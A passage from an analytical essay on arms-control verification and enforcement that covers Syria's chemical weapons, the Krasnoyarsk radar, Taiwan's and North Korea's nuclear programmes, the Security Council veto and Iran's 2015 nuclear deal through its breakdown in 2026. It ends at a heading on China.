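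The OPCW had suspected that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and from 2014 a special team compared it with documents, interviews and samples. At Barzah, a research site near Damascus, inspectors found a chemical that can form when a banned agent reacts with water. Two years later Syria had still not explained it adequately, according to Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020). Syria also said it had converted about 2,000 chemical bombs into conventional ones and then used or destroyed them. Inspectors could not confirm this. The gap resembled the one over Iraq's 6,500 bombs, but Syria, unlike Iraq, did have hidden weapons.

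By September 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, and 20 issues were still open, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). That summer Syria reported that an Israeli air strike had hit a former production site. It later said the strike had destroyed two chlorine cylinders from the Douma attack. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders about 60 km away and told Syria not to move them.

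### How investigators identified the attackers

At first, international inspectors could say only whether someone had used chemical weapons. The UN team that confirmed sarin at Ghouta in 2013 had no authority to name the attacker, and neither did the fact-finding mission that the OPCW set up the next year. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW body to identify attackers. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent. Russia vetoed the extension of the joint body's mandate in late 2017.

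In June 2018, the OPCW's members, among whom Russia has no veto, voted by more than two-thirds to replace it with an Investigation and Identification Team. The team's first report, in April 2020, found that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's staff had never formally accused a member of using chemical weapons before.

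Investigators linked the attack to Syria through several kinds of evidence. Fragments from the craters matched the M4000, a Syrian-made bomb for chemical agents. Witness accounts and flight records placed Syrian aircraft over the town at the time. The sarin also contained impurities typical of the way Syria made it. Syria's declaration had been incomplete, but inspectors had sampled the ingredients it did declare before destroying them, so investigators could recognise the impurities.

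The team's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the proof a criminal court requires. Syria refused to cooperate, so the investigators could not visit Ltamenah and relied partly on samples that other people had collected. Russia objected to the use of such samples, which are easier to tamper with. Delay also weakens evidence. The International Peace Institute (2017) says OPCW investigators can deploy in under 24 hours. After the Douma attack, however, they took two weeks to reach the site, which government and Russian forces controlled by then. In 2023 the team nevertheless blamed the Syrian air force for Douma too.

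### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. From March 2025 the inspectors visited suspected sites, interviewed former weapons scientists and took samples, including some from buried barrels that turned out to contain chemical warfare agents. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Al-Bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects* (2026) quotes a Reuters interview in which Syria's representative to the OPCW put the number at more than 70. He said searchers had also found ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment and hexamine, a stabiliser that Syria was known to use.

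Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs were of the type that fell on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and the rockets were of the type that hit Ghouta. The discovery supports what investigators had concluded years earlier without access to the sites, but it does not independently prove each attack, since it shows only that Syria had such weapons. UN News' *Syria* reports that Russia's delegate to the UN accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly.

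In June 2026 Syria added the discoveries to its declaration. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014, according to the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Set beside Assad's declaration, the discoveries look like this:

| | Declared under Assad and destroyed | Missing from his declaration |
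|---|---|---|
| **Chemicals** | About 1,300 tonnes | Sarin ingredients and agents in buried barrels; total unknown |
| **Munitions** | About 1,230, all empty | More than 70 bombs and rockets found by May 2026 |
| **Production facilities** | 27 | One more, declared in June 2026 |
| **Locations** | 26 | Over 100 suspected; at least four of the first 20 or so visited may qualify |

Syria probably gave up most of its arsenal by weight in 2014, which left less for Assad to use and for other armed groups to capture. But what it kept or rebuilt was enough for the sarin attacks of 2017. The weight of what a state has destroyed is therefore a poor measure of how safe its neighbours or its own people are. This also applies to Libya, which hid a small number of filled shells, and to Russia's Novichoks.

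### Why completeness is so hard to prove

Inspectors can count a declared stock, and the host government wants them to see it because it gets credit only for what they record. To show that the declaration is complete, inspectors also have to search the rest of the country, while the government may be moving the evidence.

Suppose a state has hidden weapons at four of 100 suspected sites (the numbers are invented), and inspectors always recognise the weapons on arrival. If they pick sites at random, they need 52 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four sites, and 99 for a 95% chance of finding all four. They will miss a fifth site that is not on their list even after 100 visits. Good intelligence, captured documents and scientists who are free to talk all shorten the search, but inspectors had little of this help under Assad.

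By June 2026, Syria's new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Even so, the OPCW reported in May 2026 that 19 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014 remained open, and that the army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Syria's representative to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, has good reason to expose what Assad hid, but he told Arms Control Today that he does not expect Syria ever to produce a fully accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

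## What happened after a violation was found

In April 2021, a year after investigators formally blamed the Syrian air force for sarin attacks, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights. The finding had few other consequences for Assad, who stayed in power for more than three years afterwards. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, had asked in a January 1961 article what would come "after detection", when governments were still arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests. He wrote that a government will cheat even if it expects to be caught, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the response.

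Iklé had worked out the argument a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), which considers four consequences for a violator: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that existed before the agreement, and military measures that go further. He expected world opinion to have little effect because people forget quickly. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, adds that Iklé thought sanctions would deter cautious governments better than bold ones, and that the injured country would struggle to maintain sanctions once it had other business with the violator.

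Restoring the old military balance is a weak deterrent, because a violator gains if it goes undetected and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Iklé therefore wanted a response that would leave the violator worse off, such as a large arms build-up. But the injured country would have to pay for the weapons and risk an arms race, so the violator might doubt that the build-up would happen.

### When cheating pays

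A simple formula makes the argument more exact. Cheating pays when

(1 − p)G + p(g − L) > V

Here p is the chance that others catch the state in time to respond, and G is what the state gains if they don't. If they do, it keeps a smaller gain, g, and suffers a penalty, L. V is what it gets by complying, and zero is its position without a treaty.

Suppose G is 10, g is 4 and V is 2. With a penalty of 8, a state that gets caught ends up at −4, so cheating beats complying only if p is below about 0.57 (8 ÷ 14). Inspectors who catch three violations in five are enough to deter cheating. With a penalty of 1, a state that gets caught still has 3, more than the 2 it would get by complying. It then does better by cheating even if detection is certain, and better inspectors make no difference until the penalty rises above 2. If the other side only restores the old balance, a violator that gets caught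 ends up at zero, and inspectors need to catch at least four violations in five.

The penalty is fixed in the formula, but other governments decide whether to impose it only after the violation, and imposing it usually has drawbacks for them too. A penalty of 8 with a one-in-eight chance of being imposed deters about as well as a certain penalty of 1. The evidence may also be ambiguous enough that governments disagree about whether anyone cheated.

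The formula also assumes that a state that complies escapes punishment, but Saddam Hussein came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever he did. If a compliant state has a 25% chance of suffering the penalty of 8 anyway, complying is worth nothing to it, and inspectors must catch 71% of violations, rather than 57%, to deter it. The formula also treats the state as one person. A dictator may care much less about a penalty that falls on the public than about one that threatens his own rule.

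Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, but the formula is still useful for asking which of them changed when a violator gave way. The answers are quite different for the Soviet Union, Taiwan and North Korea.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence discovered a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could also help direct a nationwide missile defence. Such radars took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide, so the rule was supposed to give each side years of warning. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory.

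The Soviet government said that the radar would track objects in space. Koch and colleagues point out that it faced the horizon, while a radar for tracking satellites would face upwards. Former Soviet officials later said it was for early warning. Building it legally at Norilsk, in the far north, would have been much more expensive because of the permafrost. Soviet officials had expected Washington to find the radar quickly and dismiss it as a technical breach. In the formula's terms, they thought p was close to 1 and L close to 0.

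Some American defence officials suspected that the radar had a more dangerous purpose, directing interceptors in battle. But the CIA concluded in a 1986 report that its main purpose was to fill a gap in the early-warning network, and *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) considers that report accurate.

Soviet officials knew that the radar was illegal. Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the party's Central Committee, admitted this in a December 1986 note later published by the National Security Archive. In September 1987 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, took American congressmen to the site, where the group took more than 1,000 photographs. The following month Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction.

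He still hoped to get something in return for the radar. In a November 1987 memo, six senior officials, including Shevardnadze, suggested mothballing it if the United States did the same with its radars in Greenland and England (National Security Archive, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*). As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

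The United States insisted that the radar come down. The House of Representatives had voted 416 to 0 that the radar was a violation, according to the Reagan Library (1987). But the government threatened little. In July 1988 Reagan's advisers were divided over whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States a legal right to suspend the treaty. A staff paper for Reagan, attached to Powell's *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, reported that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. It also reported a worry that declaring a breach and then doing nothing would look weak. Reagan never declared a material breach.

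Washington's main threat was to withhold future treaties, but it applied this unevenly. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an essential prerequisite for new ones, yet nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the violation still unresolved. Washington kept the condition for START. A briefing for President-elect George H. W. Bush, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, said there would be no further agreement on strategic arms until Moscow resolved the violation.

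In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had needed some time to learn the whole truth, which is hard to believe, since he had signed the 1987 memo. The demolition was slow, but by February 1993 the receiver building was down from 19 storeys to five.

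Koch and colleagues think that constant American pressure at the highest level was probably the most effective response, though they acknowledge that Moscow might have held out longer without Gorbachev. Judging by the dates, both seem to have mattered. American complaints had no effect on his predecessors, but Gorbachev also resisted for more than four years and offered several compromises that a less stubborn American government might have accepted. Moscow probably gave way because he wanted better relations, and it tore the radar down instead of mothballing it because the Americans persisted.

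The penalty hardly changed in those years, but V rose because Gorbachev needed arms cuts to reduce military spending. The radar was also unfinished, so dismantling it gave up no working defence, and American satellites could watch it being taken down.

### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan ratified the NPT in 1970, when the Kuomintang ruled the island as a one-party state under martial law. President Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 gave Taiwan's leaders reason to doubt that the United States would always defend them. That November, an American intelligence estimate concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, but would probably not make or test one. Taiwan had bought a research reactor from Canada that could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but it still needed a way to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel.

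*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified cables to show that Washington had to intervene repeatedly. In 1973 it learned that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French companies, sent a team of experts, and got an assurance that Taiwan had dropped the idea. In 1976 it discovered new talks with European companies. Taiwan promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", but within months its nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm.

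Early in 1977 an inspector found an exit from the fuel pond of a Taiwanese reactor that safeguards did not cover. No diversion was found, but the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, hand over its plutonium and give up any work that could lead to weapons material. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted. The next year American visitors suspected secret enrichment work at a military institute, and Chiang had to give another assurance. He complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

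The work started again in the 1980s. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the research institute and a CIA informant, disappeared with his family while on holiday. He had defected to the United States, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and close the reactor, and insisted that President Lee Teng-hui sign another pledge.

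The NPT does not ban reprocessing, so much of this work broke promises to the United States rather than the treaty. Washington could demand more than the treaty required because Taiwan relied on it for weapons, nuclear fuel and protection from China. Burr adds that authoritarian rule let Taiwan's leaders change course without regard to public opinion. Secrecy probably helped too, because it let Chiang give way without public humiliation.

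An ally that depends on a protector can still want a bomb. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy, whose article Miller (2016) reviews, argues that a threatened ally can never fully trust its protector's promises. The protector must therefore both threaten to abandon the ally if it builds a bomb and assure it of protection if it does not. The American assurance to Taiwan weakened in 1979, when the United States recognised Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan, although it kept selling Taiwan arms. That may be why Taiwan resumed its nuclear work.

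The United States restored the earlier situation each time but never really punished Taiwan, and Taiwan's scientists tried again, as Iklé would have expected. American pressure succeeded because p was high, thanks to repeated visits by American experts and an informant, Chang, near the top of the programme. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* calls the restrictions imposed in the 1970s essential to stopping the later work. Without Chang, though, Washington might have learned of the hot cell only after Taiwan had used it.

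### The freeze in North Korea

The United States neither protected North Korea nor traded with it, so the United States had much less to withhold. In March 1993, after inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Security Council asked it to reconsider, and in June North Korea suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor, which contained enough plutonium for around five bombs.

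The Clinton administration sought UN sanctions, prepared to reinforce its troops in South Korea and studied an air strike on Yongbyon. North Korea said sanctions would mean war. Its artillery could reach Seoul, and American commanders expected a war to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung agreed to freeze the programme while the two governments negotiated.

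According to Roberts, the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, later said sanctions had been instrumental. The Council had not yet imposed any, so any effect they had came from the threat of them. Koch and colleagues argue instead that North Korea compromised only when it faced the threat of military force. Washington was preparing for both sanctions and military action at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from this episode which threat worked.

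Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down the reactor and the reprocessing plant and stopped building two larger reactors. Technicians sealed the fuel rods in canisters, and IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor them. In return, an international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan would build two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year.

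The agreement postponed the original dispute, because North Korea did not have to account for its earlier plutonium until the key nuclear parts of the first new reactor were due to arrive. Inspectors could confirm that the listed facilities stayed shut but had no right to search the country for others.

The freeze lasted eight years. The United States estimated that the two unfinished reactors could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the promised benefits came late. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, and the builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002.

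That October an American envoy, James Kelly, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew about a secret programme to enrich uranium. His team understood the officials to have admitted it, but North Korea later denied both the programme and the admission. In November the consortium suspended the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993. The treaty's other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

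The American charge was at least partly right. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. It is less clear how far the work had got by 2002, and in 2007 American intelligence officials said they had become less confident that North Korea had been building a production plant.

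The enrichment programme was probably years from producing a bomb, while the frozen rods could supply plutonium within months. Stopping the oil gave North Korea less reason to leave the rods alone. It restarted the reactor, said it had reprocessed all the rods, and tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

The United States could have pursued the enrichment charge while keeping the inspectors at Yongbyon, even if defenders of the decision are right that continuing the oil would have rewarded cheating and that North Korea might have built uranium bombs in secret while receiving it. By cutting off the oil, the United States put a monitored stock of plutonium at risk without having a way to stop North Korea from using it.

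### Dependence, sanctions, force and rewards

Exploiting a state's dependence worked best in these cases, but only a protector can do that, and it has to care more about stopping the weapon than about upsetting its client. China supplied much of North Korea's fuel and accounted for most of its trade, so it probably had more influence there than anyone else. But it feared that severe pressure would bring down the government, send refugees across the border and perhaps bring American troops closer. Pressing Taiwan served Washington's own interests, because a Taiwanese bomb would have damaged its new relationship with Beijing.

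Sanctions probably work better as a threat than as a punishment after the fact. Once a state has a working bomb, catching the state no longer takes away much of the gain. In the earlier example, g rises from 4 to nearly 10, and the penalty must then exceed 8 to deter cheating. UN sanctions on North Korea were much harsher in 2017 than in 2006, but by then the country had tested six nuclear devices and its rulers saw the weapons as their best protection.

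Koch and colleagues conclude that the threat of military action may be the most effective way to get authoritarian governments, or states that accepted an agreement under duress, to comply. They base this on three cases, in which enforcers seldom carried out such threats. A threat of force is also less credible when the violator can retaliate, as North Korea could against Seoul. Israel took a smaller risk in September 2007, when it destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building. Force can also cause inspectors to lose access, as it did in Iran after the strikes of June 2025.

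Rewards increase V. North Korea froze Yongbyon in return for them, and the prospect of a better relationship with the West helped persuade Gorbachev. The side that gives a reward can also take it away later. But other governments may learn to cheat so that they are rewarded for stopping, and whether one administration's promise is kept depends on the next administration and on the legislature.

Responding to a violation is harder when many governments have to act together. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. If a violation threatens only a few members, states may not form a coalition willing to accept the burdens of enforcement. The United States could keep up its demand over the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years partly because it needed no other government's consent. Its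 NATO allies were less worried about the radar than it was.

### How the veto protects

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto sanctions or force against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council votes on ways to settle it peacefully. The United States therefore could not have got the Council to punish Moscow for the Krasnoyarsk radar or, decades later, the 9M729 missile. Moscow would have the same difficulty with an American violation.

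Permanent members can also protect their clients. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by building the reactor that Israel bombed, and reported Syria to the Council. Russia and China had voted against the finding, and the Council took no action. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical attacks. Diplomats who expect a veto often weaken their draft resolution or never put it to a vote. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006.

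Democracies protect their friends too, sometimes more quietly. Washington dealt with Taiwan's violations in private, so the question of a veto never arose.

If a permanent member of the UN Security Council is willing to veto sanctions against a state, that state faces only the penalties other governments can impose without the Council. These may still be substantial, since the United States can shut foreign banks out of its financial system, but they are weaker than sanctions that bind every country. The protection can also change as alliances do. Russia and China voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017, then vetoed a new round in May 2022.

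In March 2024, while Russia was using North Korean shells and missiles in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. The veto made violations harder to detect as well as to punish. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team that October, but its reports have no UN authority.

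## What happened to Iran's compliance when the nuclear deal broke down

The nuclear deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with Germany and the five permanent members of the Security Council prevented any permanent member from using its veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off, which any permanent member could veto. The Western negotiators wanted this rule because Iran had already hidden nuclear work for nearly two decades.

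Iran does not fit neatly into any of the usual types of autocracy. Voters elect a president and a parliament from candidates approved by an unelected council, but the Supreme Leader, a cleric chosen by other clerics, commands the armed forces and decides nuclear policy.

### The hidden programme

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out uranium-235. Iran acknowledged the centrifuge programme in February 2003. Building the plant had not yet broken any rule, because Iran then had to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had broken the rules by importing uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and by testing centrifuges with some of it.

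A November 2003 IAEA report, excerpted in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities*, found that Iran "had concealed many aspects" of its nuclear work. The UK government's *Iran Nuclear*, a collection of documents on the dispute, says the activities dated back as far as 18 years.

Iran had also studied how to build a bomb. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work afterwards, but had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. The IAEA found no credible signs of such work after 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program*. The coordinated effort ended within months of the exposure of Natanz and the American invasion of Iraq, and either could have prompted Iran to end it.

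The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed sanctions, but Iran kept enriching. In September 2009 it disclosed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, days before American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

### How the 2015 deal worked

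The deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. For 15 years, it also barred Iran from enriching above 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors, and from keeping more than about 203 kg of enriched uranium.

American officials wanted these limits to keep Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, at about a year. The calculation divides the enrichment work still to be done by the work that the centrifuges can do in a year:

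T = (W − w) ÷ (N × s)

Engineers measure uranium enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Making one bomb's worth of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 SWU. Starting with the uranium stock the deal permitted would save about 900, leaving 4,500. The 5,060 centrifuges would each do about 0.9 SWU of work a year, or about 4,554 in total, so the remaining enrichment would take about a year.

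Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium, more than enough for a bomb. Enriching enough of that stock to weapons grade for one bomb would have taken only about 1,500 separative work units, which the centrifuges could have done in two months. Halving the number of centrifuges alone would have raised this breakout time to four months, and shrinking the stock alone would have raised it to six. The deal needed both limits to raise it to a year.

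Breakout time covers only producing the uranium, and Iran would have needed more time to build a weapon. It also assumes that Iran would use the plants that inspectors knew about. A secret plant would have needed unreported uranium and unreported centrifuges, so the deal provided for inspectors to monitor uranium from the mines and mills onwards for 25 years, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts for 20. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of the protocol and the deal's monitoring at €10.4 million a year.

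If Iran refused inspectors access to an undeclared site, the two sides had 14 days to resolve the dispute. A commission of the parties then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three more days to comply. Decisions needed five of the commission's eight votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to remove computers or small test equipment. Uranium is harder to clean up, because inspectors can find traces of it long afterwards.

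In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions, and Iran could again sell its oil freely.

### Compliance and withdrawal

By January 2016 Iran had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, shipped some 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete. Sanctions relief then began. From 2016 to early 2018, the IAEA's regular reports showed Iran within the limits on uranium and centrifuges. Its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, twice exceeded 130 tonnes by less than a tonne, and Iran sent the excess abroad. The agency said it had visited every place it needed to. The Trump administration certified Iran's compliance to Congress twice in 2017.

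While Iran kept to the deal's limits, it was probably breaking its older duty to declare all its nuclear material. In early 2018 Israeli agents stole Iran's archive on its past nuclear weapons work from a Tehran warehouse. Inspectors later found uranium traces at several undeclared places, including Turquzabad, near Tehran. The IAEA concluded that Iran had stored there, until 2018, nuclear material or contaminated equipment from the earlier programme.

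President Donald Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, complaining that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. He could do so by announcement because Barack Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty. The United States restored its sanctions, which also punished foreign companies that traded with Iran. European governments tried to keep trade going, but most large firms left Iran.

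Iran stayed within the main limits for another year. In May 2019, after Washington stopped exempting buyers of Iranian oil from sanctions, Iran announced that it would exceed the limits in stages, at 60-day intervals, and would reverse the steps if it got the promised relief. The IAEA's figures show how its uranium stock then grew:

| Date | Total enriched uranium | Highest level in the stock |
|---|---|---|
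| May 2019 | 174 kg | 3.67% |
| February 2020 | 1,021 kg | 4.5% |
| February 2021 | 2,968 kg | 20% |
| February 2023 | 3,761 kg | 60% |
| June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 60% |

Iran's most serious steps away from the deal followed attacks on its nuclear programme. After the assassination of Iran's leading weapons scientist in November 2020, parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections, over the objections of President Hassan Rouhani's government. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's monitoring in February 2021. It began enriching to 60% that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

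By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Enriching about 50 kg of it for one bomb would take about 60 separative work units, around 1% of the work needed when starting from natural uranium. Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, had fallen from a year to days or weeks.

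### Bombing sites under safeguards

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to explain the uranium traces. The finding was not based on the 60% uranium, because the NPT sets no limit on enrichment. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June.

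Israel said Iran was close to having a nuclear bomb. U.S. intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one, though its uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

Israel had attacked a safeguarded site before, in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Security Council unanimously condemned the raid but imposed no penalty. Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the attack made Saddam more committed to a secret weapons programme. The IAEA's members later resolved that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, but such resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, and an attacker can claim that the facility was not peaceful.

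Inspectors left Iran by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with them. In August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions. Only four of the UN Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned at the end of September. The mechanism worked as its designers intended, but it could not make Russia and China, which called the move invalid, enforce the sanctions.

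Inspectors regained some access for a few months. By late February 2026 they had visited nearly all the undamaged sites but none of the bombed ones, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and inspections stopped. A memorandum of 17 June called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement, but Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to a Persian version of an IAEA report published by Tabnak, an Iranian news site.

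In September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely.

### What inspectors can see now

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA's Board met in November 2026. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 declared facilities in Iran. Seven that had contained nuclear material were hit in June 2025. The agency does not know where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains uranium.

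Satellite photographs can partly replace inspectors. Early in 2026, they showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but they could not show whether the vehicles were carrying any of it away. The agency believes that more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% is still at one site, but it has not been able to check.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said in its November report that it could not conclude that "there has been no diversion", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not mean the agency has evidence of diversion. Iran says normal inspections are impossible while American threats continue, and that it will accept inspections again only as part of a wider agreement. The fear of another attack is reasonable, but it does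 not explain why Iran has also kept inspectors out of undamaged sites since February.

Iran might now struggle to account for all its uranium even if it wanted to cooperate, because some of it may be buried in collapsed tunnels or scattered in wrecked buildings. Inspectors would have to decide whether any missing material had been destroyed or hidden, much as they had to in Iraq.

### Did the deal hold or only postpone the programme?

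Defenders of the deal say that it worked until the United States left, and the timing supports them. Iran stayed within the limits on uranium and centrifuges while it was getting sanctions relief. It waited a year after losing most of that relief, then broke the limits openly and in steps that it could mostly reverse. A government using the deal as cover for building a bomb would have had little reason to announce each breach to the inspectors.

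Critics answer that Iran never gave up the programme. It kept its weapons archive and undeclared remnants of its past nuclear work, and the deal let it continue research on better centrifuges. The main limit on centrifuge numbers would have expired in early 2026, and Iran could then legally have built a much larger enrichment industry, with its economy restored.

Both accounts can be true. Iran probably complied because it benefited from doing so, while keeping the knowledge and equipment to resume later. It is still disputed whether Iran meant to build weapons once the limits expired, or only to be able to build them. Iranian records from 2015 to 2018, like those that American forces captured in Iraq, might settle this, as might a count of centrifuge parts. The critics' case would be much stronger if it turned out that Iran had secretly made rotors while inspectors were monitoring the declared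 workshops, and weaker if production records and surviving parts matched the inspectors' figures.

Iran's behaviour after 2018 is less useful evidence of its original intentions, since losing sanctions relief and being bombed could have changed its leaders' minds. If Iran builds a bomb now, the deal's critics will say that it always meant to, and the deal's defenders will say that the attacks drove it to. The best test would have been to see what Iran did when the deal's limits expired with sanctions still lifted, but the American withdrawal made that impossible.

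### What other autocracies may learn

Iran's experience could discourage other autocrats from accepting inspectors. The sanctions relief it received for complying lasted little more than two years and depended on an American election. In the deterrence formula, the value of complying collapsed even though Iran had kept to the limits. Inspectors were still in the country when the bombing began, and their presence did not protect it. Their public reports had also described the main plants for years, though Israel and the United States had their own intelligence. North Korea, which left the NPT and tested a bomb, has not suffered such an attack, while Gaddafi was overthrown after giving up his nuclear programme.

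Nobody bombed Iran's nuclear plants while the deal was working. The strikes came after Iran had cut back monitoring and accumulated uranium close to weapons grade, but before it had a weapon to deter an attack. Secrecy would not necessarily have been safer, since Israel destroyed Syria's undeclared reactor in 2007. For a ruler who does not yet have a bomb, accepting full inspection may be the safest course, provided the other side cannot easily take back what it gave in return. The deal let Western governments restore sanctions within weeks if Iran cheated, but when the United States left, it gave Iran no comparable remedy except to start breaking the limits itself.

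## What is known of China's compliance

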